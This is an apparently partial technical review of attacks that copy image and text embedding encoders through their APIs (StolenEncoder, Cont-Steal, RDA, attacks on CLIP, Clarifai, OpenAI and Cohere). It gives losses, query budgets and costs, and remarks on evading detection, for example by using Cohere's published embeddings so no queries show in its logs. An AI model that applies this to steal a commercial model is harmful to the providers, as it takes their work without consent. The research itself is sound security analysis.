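StolenEncoder uses altered images but no contrastive loss. Sha and colleagues describe the InfoNCE attack as using a contrastive loss but no altered images. With STL10 queries, either feature alone closed most of the gap between the basic attack and Cont-Steal, and using both added only a few more points. With queries from the target's own training data, the basic attack already worked fairly well, so there was less to gain.

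Sha and colleagues also report that the negative pairs within the surrogate's own vectors are essential, and that removing them cut agreement with the target from 0.817 to 0.314 in one test. This is hard to reconcile with the InfoNCE result, which reached an agreement of 0.806 on a similar target without such pairs. The results table labels the removed term as the negative pairs with the target's vectors, which would explain the drop much better.

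The surrogate's architecture made little difference. Copies of a ResNet-18 that used five different architectures scored between 0.811 and 0.842. The target's training method may matter more. With STL10 queries, Cont-Steal reached 0.942 agreement with a public vision transformer (ViT), but only 0.624 with MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MAE's training doesn't require similar vectors for altered versions of the same image, which may be why an attack that relies on this similarity did worse.

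### What Cont-Steal costs

Sha and colleagues put the cost of training their SimCLR target at $58.68, for 20 hours on a rented graphics card. They put the cost of copying it at $11.83, with $1.83 for 37 minutes of training and $10 for 10,000 queries, at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000.

That query cost looks too low. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Refine, Discriminate and Align* that Cont-Steal sends a newly altered version of every image to the API in every epoch, so *N* images and *L* epochs require *N* × *L* queries. For 10,000 images and 100 epochs, the attacker would need a million queries and pay $1,000, about 17 times what it cost to train the target. To stay within $10 at 100 epochs, the attacker would have to use only 100 images or reuse stored vectors.

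A commercial encoder costs far more than $58.68 to train, so copying one could save money even if the attacker pays the full bill. At Google's current price, embedding a million images costs $120. The number of queries may be a bigger problem than the price, because more queries take longer to send and are easier for the provider to notice.

### Averaging several views of each image

Wu and colleagues tried to match Cont-Steal's accuracy with fewer queries. They also doubted StolenEncoder's shortcut of using the target's vector for one version of an image in place of its vectors for other versions. They passed 500 altered crops of each of five images through an encoder trained on CIFAR10, and some of the vectors fell among those of a different image. The shortcut may therefore be inaccurate, especially for images unlike the training data.

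Their attack, RDA, sends *n* altered crops of each image to the API before training starts, and stores the average of the returned vectors as the image's prototype:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} f_t(\tilde{x}_{i,c})$$

They use *n* = 10. The surrogate then trains against the prototypes without further queries. Part of the loss is contrastive and resembles Cont-Steal's, with prototypes in place of the target's vectors. The other part pulls each surrogate vector towards its own prototype in both length and direction:

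$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log \mathrm{SE}_i - \log \mathrm{CS}_i\right)$$

SE is the squared distance between the surrogate's vectors and the prototype, and CS is their cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both are averaged over several altered versions of the image. The logarithm makes the surrogate keep improving when it is already close to the prototype. Cutting the squared distance from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.29, while cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.12.

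For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues gave every attack the same 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The figures are the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR100 | GTSRB | MNIST | Mean of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 2,500 | 45.4 | 20.3 | 96.2 | 64.0 |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 98.8 | 82.1 |
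| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 73.9 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| RDA, one view per image | 2,500 | 77.5 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 89.8 |
| RDA, ten views per image | 25,000 | 83.1 | 101.6 | 99.3 | 93.7 |

RDA matched Cont-Steal with 1% of the queries. The result in that row involves no averaging because each image has only one stored vector, so the improvement over StolenEncoder must come from the loss and the rest of the training procedure. Averaging ten views raised the mean by about four more points.

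An attacker with plenty of images might do better to query each image once than to average over several views of it. With a fixed budget of 2,500 queries, Wu and colleagues got 76.36% on CIFAR10 from 2,500 images with one view each, 71.44% from 1,250 images with two views, and 65.38% from 500 images with five. Since unlabelled photographs are free online but queries are not, repeated views make sense mainly when suitable images are scarce.

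StolenEncoder reaches 63.7% of the target's accuracy on GTSRB here, compared with 98% in its own paper. Both groups used 2,500 images to copy a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10. But Liu and colleagues used a larger surrogate and trained downstream classifiers with two hidden layers rather than linear probes. The ranking in the table may therefore depend partly on how Wu and colleagues set up the competing attacks.

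MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is too easy to show much about the quality of a copy, since even the basic attack kept 96% of the target's accuracy. On harder tasks the copies fell further behind. RDA kept 79.8% on Food101, which has 101 kinds of dishes, and 57.4% on a set of 200 bird species, and Cont-Steal kept slightly less on both. A service that customers use to make fine distinctions would be harder to copy than most of these experiments suggest.

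### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has focused on attackers who face a defence or lack good images. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends existing attacks by detecting deliberate distortions in the returned vectors and trying to undo them before training, which raised the attacks' accuracy by up to 24.63%. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on B4B, a defence that degrades the vectors of customers whose queries cover too much of the embedding space.

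In *Data Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self Supervised Learning*, Wang (2025) correctly objects that attackers rarely have images resembling the provider's private training data, but the earlier attacks often worked without them. Sha and colleagues' copy of the ViT reached 0.944 agreement when the queries were photographs of house numbers, but only 0.696 when they were Fashion-MNIST's greyscale pictures of clothing. A data-free attack would therefore be most useful to someone with only very limited images.

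Newer work has not clearly displaced the older methods. *DiMEx* (2026), a paper on model extraction without access to the training data, still gives StolenEncoder and Cont-Steal as its examples of attacks on encoders.

### Why the papers disagree about the best loss

Each group recommends a different loss, and some of the results contradict each other. All the targets in this table were encoders trained on CIFAR10.

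| Source | Query images | Downstream task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | 1,000 from SVHN | CIFAR10 | MSE 43.4, InfoNCE 38.6 |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | 50,000 from SVHN | CIFAR10 | MSE 61.6, InfoNCE 71.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,500 from ImageNet | GTSRB | Euclidean 79.4, cosine 61.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet, ten views each | Mean of seven | MSE 61.0, cosine 72.5, InfoNCE 69.4 |
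| Sha and colleagues | STL10 | CIFAR10 | MSE 50.0, InfoNCE 79.7 |

The query budget explains part of this. In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiment, MSE led with 1,000 queries and tied with InfoNCE at 10,000. With more queries, MSE stalled at around 60% while InfoNCE kept improving. They conclude that MSE suits small budgets and InfoNCE larger ones. Wu and colleagues' results don't fit that rule, because InfoNCE beat MSE by eight points with only 2,500 images.

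The length of the vectors matters too. Suppose the target returns (3, 4). A surrogate that returns (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 1 but is 5 units away. One that returns (4, 3) has a lower similarity, 0.96, but is only 1.4 units away. A cosine loss is therefore lower for (6, 8), while a distance loss is lower for (4, 3). Liu and colleagues attribute the cosine loss's poor results to the fact that it ignores length, but Wu and colleagues found that cosine did much better than MSE.

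The two groups used slightly different distance losses. Liu and colleagues used unsquared Euclidean distance, whose gradient with respect to the surrogate's vector has the same size for every image. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance, so a few badly matched images can dominate training.

The best loss also depends on how the query images relate to the downstream task. Dziedzic and colleagues copied their ImageNet encoder with 50,000 CIFAR10 images. On CIFAR10, the copy scored 75.7% with MSE and 61.8% with InfoNCE, but on STL10 it scored 27.3% with MSE and 56.8% with InfoNCE. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the contrastive part of their loss did better on traffic signs and the matching part did better on house numbers. They suspect that matching vectors closely makes the surrogate overfit to the query images.

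Differences in code probably explain some of the disagreement. KL divergence was almost useless in Sha and colleagues' experiments but averaged 70.6% in Wu and colleagues' tests, ahead of InfoNCE. A difference that large is hard to explain by the choice of images.

Some services, including OpenAI's, return vectors of length 1. If the attacker scales the surrogate's vectors to length 1 too, the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so minimizing MSE is equivalent to minimizing a cosine loss. The attacker still must choose between matching vectors one at a time and using a contrastive loss, but it can try both on the stored vectors without sending more queries.

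## Tests on ImageNet, CLIP and Clarifai encoders

Most of the targets so far were small encoders the researchers had trained themselves. Liu and colleagues also tried StolenEncoder, their attack that reuses each stored vector for altered versions of the image, on three encoders built by companies. The first was a ResNet-50 that Google had trained with SimCLR on ImageNet. The second was CLIP's image encoder, a modified ResNet-50 that returns 1,024 numbers per image. The third was General Embedding, a paid service from the image-recognition company Clarifai, which has not published the encoder's architecture, training data or training method.

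Only Clarifai's encoder was a real black box. Anyone can download the Google and CLIP encoders, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no practical reason to steal them. The researchers used these two as stand-ins for large encoders that companies might keep private in future.

The query images all came from STL10 and were resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Liu and colleagues sent 64,058 images to Google's encoder, all 113,000 to CLIP and 5,000 to Clarifai. They picked STL10 so that the queries would come from a different source than the Google encoder's training images. But STL10's creators had taken its photographs from ImageNet, so the two sources differ less than they appear to.

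| Accuracy (%) | Queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | Hours to train the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ImageNet encoder | – | 98.18 | 91.49 | 72.73 | 75.29 | – |
| Copy | 64,058 | 98.70 | 89.91 | 78.56 | 76.96 | 30.4 |
| CLIP image encoder | – | 98.66 | 90.37 | 70.87 | 80.46 | – |
| Copy | 113,000 | 96.56 | 84.75 | 71.27 | 74.50 | 53.9 |
| Clarifai General Embedding | – | 97.39 | 89.57 | 67.21 | 61.00 | – |
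| Copy | 5,000 | 97.04 | 88.15 | 68.42 | 58.16 | 0.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the copies kept at least 93% of their targets' accuracy. They rounded up the lowest figure, which was 92.6% for CLIP on traffic signs (74.50% accuracy for the copy and 80.46% for the target). A ratio of accuracies also makes the losses look small. On Fashion-MNIST, CLIP's copy kept 94% of the target's accuracy but made 58% more mistakes, with an error rate of 15.25% compared with the target's 9.63%.

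### What weaker encoders score on the same tasks

Some of these tasks barely need an encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that a linear classifier on raw pixels scores 92.5% on MNIST, which is 94% of CLIP's score.

A better check is a baseline trained on the query images without the API. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for the three company encoders, but another experiment in their paper comes close to one for CLIP. In that experiment, they trained a small SimCLR encoder on 105,000 STL10 images, nearly the same collection that they later sent to CLIP.

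| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image encoder | 98.66 | 90.37 | 70.87 | 80.46 |
| Copy of CLIP, 113,000 STL10 queries | 96.56 | 84.75 | 71.27 | 74.50 |
| SimCLR encoder trained on STL10, no queries | 97.63 | 89.98 | 56.97 | 74.97 |
| SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, no queries | 97.90 | 89.44 | 59.63 | 80.67 |

The STL10 encoder beat the copy of CLIP on three of the four tasks, though only narrowly on traffic signs. The CIFAR10 encoder matched CLIP itself on traffic signs.

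The copy clearly outperformed CLIP on SVHN, probably because of its own architecture and training rather than anything it learned from CLIP, as with the copy that beat its VGG19 target. When Liu and colleagues copied three small encoders with at most 5,250 queries each, the copies also beat their targets on SVHN, scoring between 73.5% and 77.5% while the targets scored between 57.0% and 62.2%.

The comparison isn't exact, because the small encoders were ResNet-18s that used 32×32-pixel images, while the copy of CLIP was a ResNet-34 that used enlarged versions. The smaller size may suit digits and clothing, since the original pictures are about that size. Even so, these four tasks can't show whether the copy acquired whatever makes CLIP better than an encoder that one person can train in a day. Tasks with many similar categories would be more informative, and Wu and colleagues' copies of a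 much smaller encoder fell furthest behind on those tasks.

The Clarifai result has the same weakness, but it does show that the attack runs against a commercial API whose workings the attacker doesn't know, and that 5,000 queries are enough to come within three points of the service on easy tasks.

### What the copies cost

Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries, so 5,000 queries cost $16. The four downstream datasets contain 291,128 training and test images in total, and Liu and colleagues paid $931.60 to embed each image once through the API. A customer with a copy of the encoder could compute these embeddings on its own computer.

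The $16 leaves out the attacker's computing, which adds little to the cost for Clarifai. Training took about six minutes, or about 30 cents at the $2.93 per hour that Sha and colleagues used for a faster graphics card. At the same rate, training the copy of CLIP would cost about $158. Its 113,000 queries would cost $362 at Clarifai's price, but only about $14 at Google's price in late 2026, so computing would now be the larger expense.

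Cheaper queries also reduce the benefit of copying an encoder. At Google's price, embedding all 291,128 images costs about $35, so copying isn't worthwhile for someone with only these four tasks. It would be worthwhile only for an attacker with far more images to embed or with its own customers.

Liu and colleagues trained their copy of CLIP in 53.9 hours on one graphics card. They compare this with 255,744 GPU-hours for the original, a ratio of more than 4,700, but that figure is for a different encoder, RN50x64, which OpenAI trained for 18 days on 592 graphics cards. RN50x64 is the largest ResNet in the CLIP paper and uses about 64 times the compute of a ResNet-50, while the encoder they copied has the input size and vector length of the smallest. Dividing 255,744 by 64 gives roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, about 74 times what the copy took. This estimate is rough because the graphics cards were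 different too.

The saving was even smaller for Google's encoder. Liu and colleagues put the original's training time at 192 hours on a TPU v3, Google's AI chip, and the copy's at 30.4 hours on one graphics card.

### Keeping image vectors aligned with text

Much of CLIP's value comes from using its image and text encoders together, either to search images with text or to classify them without labelled examples (zero-shot classification). In zero-shot classification, a user writes a label for each class and embeds the labels with the text encoder. Each image then gets the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

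A copy of the image encoder can do these jobs only if its vectors lie close to the target's. A surrogate that swapped numbers within each vector, like the one in the toy example, could fail badly at both. Liu and colleagues trained a new classifier for every task, so their tests could not have detected this failure. Sha and colleagues report that Cont-Steal works on CLIP, but they also evaluate copies by training a new layer on top of them.

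StolenEncoder should preserve some alignment between image and text vectors, since its loss pulls the surrogate's vectors towards the target's. The attacker still needs text vectors. For classification, they can embed each label once through the API and store the result. Search is harder because users keep typing new queries, so the attacker must either copy the text encoder too or pay to embed each query.

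The clearest measurement of copied alignment comes from outside computer vision, in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests attacks on GraphCLIP, which embeds the nodes of a graph, such as academic papers linked by citations. GraphCLIP's developers trained its graph encoder to match a public text encoder, which they left unchanged. An attacker can therefore use the same text encoder and only has to copy the graph encoder.

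Xu and colleagues sent graphs from GraphCLIP's five training datasets to its encoder and trained three smaller networks on the returned vectors with a squared-error loss. They used none of the text descriptions from GraphCLIP's training. They then paired each copy with the public text encoder, tested zero-shot classification on seven other graphs, and averaged the results.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Same label as the target (%) |
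|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP | 128.0 | 62.4 | – |
| GraphGPS copy | 11.1 | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| GAT copy | 2.9 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| GCN copy | 1.0 | 61.8 | 80.2 |

Matching vectors was enough to transfer the alignment. The GAT copy was almost as accurate as a target 44 times its size, but the two gave different labels for about one input in six. The copy that agreed with the target most often was the least accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of how closely a copy matches its target.

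Xu and colleagues also prove a condition under which the alignment carries over. Suppose the surrogate's vector is within a distance *ε* of the target's for every queried node, and every new node lies within *ε* of some queried node under both encoders. By the triangle inequality, the two encoders' vectors for a new node, $f_s$ and $f_t$, are then at most 3*ε* apart. If the surrogate picks label *a* and the target picks label *b*, with text vectors $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ of length 1, then:

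$$f_s \cdot (Z_a - Z_b) = (f_s - f_t)\cdot(Z_a - Z_b) + f_t \cdot (Z_a - Z_b) \leq 3\varepsilon\,\lVert Z_a - Z_b\rVert \leq 6\varepsilon$$

The term $f_t \cdot (Z_a - Z_b)$ cannot be positive, because the target scored *b* at least as high as *a*. The surrogate can therefore score the wrong label, *a*, at most 6*ε* above *b*. By the same algebra, the encoders can disagree only when the target scored *b* at most 6*ε* above *a*. With *ε* = 0.05, that margin is 0.3 in cosine similarity, so the encoders could still disagree often.

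The condition that queries lie near every new input matters in practice. When Xu and colleagues trained the GCN copy only on queries from Reddit, it reached 34.0% accuracy on Cora, a graph of academic papers, while the target reached 64.9%. An attacker who wants CLIP's ability to classify almost anything would need similarly broad queries. STL10's labelled images cover only ten classes, though its unlabelled images are more varied.

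Xu and colleagues argue that their method would also work on image encoders like CLIP's, but did not test this. A private service might be harder to copy, because its provider could keep the text encoder secret as well.

*Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service* (2023) tests a watermark by simulating an attacker who copies CLIP from its image and text vectors. The attacker's network is OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP. If it started with OpenCLIP's trained weights, it could already align images with text before the attacker sent any queries, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much an attacker can learn from the API.

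Distillation research provides better evidence that vector matching works for images. *CLIP-KD* (2023) compares several ways to train a small CLIP model with help from a larger one. Matching the larger model's vectors with MSE was the best single method, raising zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 3.6 percentage points. It also increased the share of image-text searches that ranked the correct result first, by 1.9 points on MSCOCO and 4.2 points on Flickr. *CLIP-RD* (2026) adds losses that compare the relations between vectors and reaches 57.2% on ImageNet, 1.8 points above CLIP-KD and 21.7 points above its baseline. Both studies used full access to the larger model and plenty of captioned images, which an attacker may lack.

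### Matching open encoders at large scale

NVIDIA's RADIO models show how well vector matching can work with ample data and compute. Each model is a student that learns to imitate several open image encoders at once. In the usual design, described in *RADIO1D* (2026), the student produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each small patch. A separate small network for each teacher, called an adaptor head, converts these vectors into that teacher's space. Training minimises a weighted sum of the mismatches between the converted vectors and the teachers' own.

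*RADSeg* (2025) explains that the student acquires image-text alignment through the summary vector, because CLIP and its successor SigLIP align only that vector with text. *SigLino* (2025) applies the same approach to two teachers, and its goals include image-text alignment and fidelity to each teacher.

In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) used three teacher models: SigLIP2, an image-text model from Google; DINOv3, a self-supervised image encoder from Meta; and SAM3, also from Meta, which outlines the objects in an image that match a text prompt. The larger student model has 631 million parameters, compared with 1.2 billion for the SigLIP2 encoder and 6.7 billion for DINOv3.

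| Test | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | SigLIP2 | 86.39 | 86.59 |
| ADE20k segmentation, linear probe | DINOv3 | 55.9 | 55.20 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | SigLIP2 | 84.75 | 83.09 |
| Object outlines, inside SAM3 | SAM3 | 54.1 | 44.7 |

Even with open teachers, a copy that is useful on its own is easier to make than one that can replace a teacher. The student did about as well as its teachers on nearest-neighbour classification and linear probes, which use its vectors on their own. It lost 1.7 points when its vectors had to work with SigLIP2's text encoder, and 9.4 points when it replaced the image encoder inside SAM3. The SAM3 gap depended on the images. The student scored 45.9 against SAM3's 47.3 on a set dominated by natural photographs, but 27.3 against 42.5 on a set called "wiki_common".

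Ranzinger and colleagues had particular trouble matching SigLIP2, and part of the reason applies to any attack on a CLIP-style encoder. SigLIP2's summary vectors all point in fairly similar directions. Their typical angle from the average direction is about 48°, compared with about 85° for DINOv3. In a narrow cone like this, a small error can move a vector past many of its neighbours. Ranzinger and colleagues therefore divide the squared angle between the student's vector *x* and the teacher's vector *y* by the teacher's average squared spread:

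$$L_{\mathrm{angle}}(x, y) = \frac{\Theta(x, y)^2}{\mathrm{Disp}(\Theta_y)}$$

The spread is 0.694 for SigLIP2 and 2.186 for DINOv3, so a 10° error is about three times as large relative to the spread for SigLIP2. For the same reason, a high average cosine similarity between a copy and its target is weak evidence of a good copy unless embeddings of different images are much less similar to one another.

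An attacker would have a harder job than Ranzinger and colleagues at NVIDIA did. They could run the teachers as often as they liked, on new crops and at many image sizes, whereas an attacker pays for each vector. A rich attacker might be able to afford this, since embedding 400 million images, as many as CLIP's training set held, would cost $48,000 at Google's price. But Ranzinger and colleagues also trained on the teachers' patch vectors, which an attacker can't get from a service that returns only one vector per image.

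## Copying commercial text-embedding services

The image surrogates started from random weights. An attacker copying a text encoder can instead start from a free language model such as BERT, which has already learned a great deal about English. The attacker then only has to train it to reproduce the target's embedding of each text.

In *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) attacked text encoders that they had prepared themselves. They took three public language models of very different sizes (TinyBERT, BERT base and RoBERTa large) and fine-tuned them on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack that needed the fewest queries used one for every 40 examples in the target's training set.

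The set-up helped the attacker a lot. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, point out that the attacker knew the target's architecture and training data, and so could start from the same or a similar network and send queries from the same datasets. They also object that the targets specialised in one task and that the test, SentEval, predates BERT. A commercial service has to handle search queries, legal documents and product reviews, and its provider rarely explains how it trained the encoder. The factor of 40 is therefore a poor guide to what copying such a service would take.

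### The attack on OpenAI and Cohere

Tamber and colleagues at the University of Waterloo attacked two live services without inside knowledge. One was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers per text and accepts up to 8,192 tokens. The other was Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, the company's flagship at the time, which returns 1,024 numbers and accepts up to 512 tokens.

The first version of the paper used surrogates with the architecture of BERT base, which has 110 million parameters. The conference version (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2025) adds BERT large. BERT base produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the surrogate averages these vectors into one for the whole text. That vector is too short to compare with the target's, so a linear layer converts it to 1,024 or 3,072 numbers. The attacker trains this layer together with the rest of the network.

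The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the target's vector and the surrogate's for the same text. Both services return vectors of length 1, so matching the direction is enough to match the whole vector.

The query set came from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and short web passages. Tamber and colleagues removed passages that repeated the beginning or end of another, which left about 8.4 million passages and 809,000 queries. They set aside half a million of these texts to monitor training and trained on the remaining 8.7 million. The attack didn't use MS MARCO's labels showing which passage answers which query. Training on the full set for up to 50 epochs took 98 hours on one A100 graphics card.

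### How well the copies search

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on BEIR, a set of search benchmarks covering subjects from finance to biomedicine. In one test, the copy embedded the queries and the API embedded the passages. In another, the copy embedded both.

Cohere's model scored 52.8 nDCG@10 on average. Its copy, which used BERT large as the surrogate, averaged 51.9 when it embedded only queries and 47.1 when it embedded both queries and documents. OpenAI's model scored 52.5, and its copy scored 46.7 when it embedded both.

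The 2024 results for the smaller surrogates vary a lot between collections, which these averages don't show. The table gives nDCG@10 for seven of the 17 BEIR collections that Tamber and colleagues used, and the average for all 17.

| Collection | Cohere API | Copy: queries | Copy: both | OpenAI API | Copy: queries | Copy: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 81.8 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 76.9 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
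| FEVER (fact-checking) | 89.0 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 71.2 | 61.6 |
| NQ (general questions) | 61.6 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 45.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 42.1 | 41.6 | 34.9 | 54.7 | 47.8 | 36.2 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 88.7 | 88.1 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 71.8 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 54.0 | 43.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 37.6 |
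| Average of 17 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 43.3 |

The copy could replace the API for most queries for someone who already has an index built with Cohere's model. It lost less than a point on five of these seven collections, but 11 points on ArguAna. It was much weaker as a complete replacement for the service, losing 21 points on FEVER and 13 on NQ.

The copies did far better on the kind of text they had trained on. On two test sets drawn from MS MARCO, the copy of Cohere's model, used to embed both queries and passages, scored 71.3 and 70.3, while the API scored 69.6 and 72.5. Most of the loss on BEIR therefore seems to come from unfamiliar subjects, and an attacker could probably reduce it by querying the API with a wider range of texts.

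As with images, reporting a copy's score as a share of its target's makes the copy look better than it is. The published copies kept about 89% of their targets' BEIR averages, but keyword search also scores well on this benchmark. Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025), in *LEAF*, list scores for BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. On the 13 collections that appear in both papers, BM25 averages 43.5. The 2024 copy of Cohere's model averages 47.3, compared with 55.4 for Cohere's API, and the copy of OpenAI's averages 45.3, compared with 54.9. These copies thus captured only about a third of Cohere's advantage over keyword search and a sixth of OpenAI's. The published copies are somewhat better, but they still wouldn't give an attacker a drop-in rival to OpenAI.

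### Why embedding both sides usually costs more

Tamber and colleagues suggest that embedding only the queries leaves less room for error. A little algebra shows why. Let *q* be the target's vector for a query and $d_1$ and $d_2$ its vectors for two competing passages. The search engine ranks the passages by the sign of $q \cdot (d_1 - d_2)$. If the surrogate's query vector is $q + e_q$, where $e_q$ is its error, the comparison becomes:

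$$(q + e_q)\cdot(d_1 - d_2) = q\cdot(d_1 - d_2) + e_q\cdot(d_1 - d_2)$$

The second term can't exceed the length of $e_q$ times the distance between the two passages. For example, if the error has length 0.3 and the passages have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (a distance of 0.45), the error shifts the comparison by at most 0.13. Passages that compete closely for the top rank tend to have similar vectors, so the error affects their comparison the least.

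If the surrogate also embeds the passages, each gets an error of its own, $e_1$ or $e_2$, which adds a third term:

$$(q + e_q)\cdot(e_1 - e_2)$$

If the errors have length 0.3 and the surrogate query vector has length 1, this term can reach 0.6, no matter how close the target's embeddings of the two passages are. The same problem arises if the surrogate embeds only the passages and the API embeds the queries.

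These are worst cases, and errors can also cancel. A surrogate that distorts queries and passages in the same way can still rank passages correctly, as the toy surrogate with two numbers swapped does. This may explain the result for OpenAI on TREC-COVID, where the copy scored 49.6 when it embedded the queries and OpenAI embedded the passages, but 61.1 when it embedded both. For most collections, though, the extra errors outweighed any cancellation.

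### What the attack costs

Tamber and colleagues estimate that embedding the training and monitoring texts would cost $88 with OpenAI and $68 with Cohere. These figures are consistent with the prices per token. At OpenAI's price of $0.13 per million tokens, $88 buys 677 million tokens, and at Cohere's price of $0.10, $68 buys 680 million. Either total averages about 74 tokens per text across about 9.2 million texts, which is reasonable for passages of a few lines.

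Computing power costs between $77 and $198 in the published version. The whole attack therefore costs between $145 (with the cheaper embeddings and training run) and $286 (with the more expensive of each). In the 2024 version, the maximum is $216, made up of $88 for OpenAI's vectors and about $128 for 98 hours on an A100 at $1.30 an hour. None of these totals includes failed runs or the researchers' time.

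Prices have changed little since then. OpenAI still charges $0.13 per million tokens. Embedding the same texts would cost about $102 with gemini-embedding-001 and $57 with voyage-4-large, whose first 200 million tokens are free. Sending them at a million tokens per minute would take about 11 hours. *Embedding Inference Attack (2026)*, a paper on identifying the encoder behind a search system, notes that Tamber and colleagues assume unrestricted access to the API. A provider might object if it noticed 11 hours of continuous bulk embedding, although a new customer indexing a large archive would look much the same.

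An attacker copying Cohere's model may not need to query the API, because Cohere had published its embeddings of the MS MARCO passages, most of the training queries, and many BEIR collections. These files let researchers compare search methods without paying to embed millions of texts, but an attacker could also use them as free training data. This would remove nearly all of the $68 cost and leave no suspicious queries in Cohere's logs.

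### How many texts an attacker needs

The 2024 version also tested smaller query sets. This table shows nDCG@10 averaged over five BEIR collections and the two MS MARCO test sets when the copy embeds both queries and passages. The last OpenAI score is an average of the paper's individual results.

| Training texts | Copy of Cohere | Copy of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.0 | 45.2 |
| 200,000 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
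| 400,000 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| 8.7 million | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| API | 58.4 | 57.3 |

At 74 tokens per text, 100,000 texts cost less than a dollar to embed with either service. Using 87 times as many texts raised the scores by only 3.0 points for Cohere and 5.4 for OpenAI, and the extra data may not account for all of that. The copies trained on the full set started from Contriever, a version of BERT base with further training for search, while the smaller experiments started from plain BERT. Tamber and colleagues found Contriever slightly better than plain BERT.

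The variety of the training texts may matter more than their number, since all of these copies were trained only on MS MARCO. Vujanic and Rückstieß, at MongoDB, trained a much smaller student model on about 6.6 million texts from nine sources, including web pages, news, medical questions, shopping questions, and 800,000 definitions and facts they generated with a language model. In trial runs, queries helped more than documents, but the best results came from using both.

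Their student has 23 million parameters, fewer than any of Tamber and colleagues' surrogates. It learned from the vectors of arctic-embed-m-v1.5, an open encoder with 109 million parameters, and training took up to 100 hours on one A100. On their selection of BEIR collections, the student scored 53.9, which is 96% of the teacher's 56.1. The score rose to 54.8 when the student embedded only the queries.

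This experiment also has a baseline that most extraction papers lack, a model of the student's size trained directly. The teacher's developers had trained this model, arctic-embed-xs, with the same data and procedure as the teacher, and it scored 50.9. The student, which copied the larger model's vectors, scored three points higher. Vujanic and Rückstieß conclude that a small network can imitate a well-organised embedding space more easily than it can build one.

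The teacher was an open model, but the method needs only its output vectors, so it would work the same way through an API. It is less clear how well it would work on a much larger commercial encoder. A second student, copied from a 335-million-parameter encoder, scored 76.9 on classification, close to its teacher's 79.1. On search, the student scored 47.3 against the teacher's 55.4, or 51.8 when the teacher embedded the documents. Search seems to be the hardest ability to copy, and it is the main reason customers buy embeddings.

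### Which loss works for text

In the published version of their paper, Tamber and colleagues reported a score of 52.1 for the cosine loss and scores of 47.1 and 21.2 for two contrastive losses. This reverses the usual result for images, where contrastive losses tended to do better once the query set was large.

Vujanic and Rückstieß offer a plausible reason. Their loss is the distance between the student's vector and the teacher's, so it provides a target for every number in the vector, while a contrastive loss specifies only that some pairs should be closer than others. Contrastive training also benefits from large batches, sometimes tens of thousands of texts, but their method worked well with 32. After one epoch, the average distance from the teacher's vectors was 0.42 with batches of 32 and 0.46 with batches of 256. Adding losses that use the teacher's internal activity, which an API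 would hide, didn't improve the results.

The difference from images may arise because the text copy starts from a pretrained language model, which already gives different texts different vectors. A contrastive loss is therefore less necessary to keep them apart than it is for an image network that starts from random weights.

The best student model that Vujanic and Rückstieß trained still produced vectors about 0.3 away from the teacher's on average, with both sets scaled to length 1. They call the amount of error that a search system can tolerate its robustness margin. Based on the trend across their training runs, they suggest that a copy could search as well as its teacher without matching its vectors exactly. None of their copies got that far, so this is an extrapolation, but it fits with how well an imperfect copy already searched.

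### Copying two services at once

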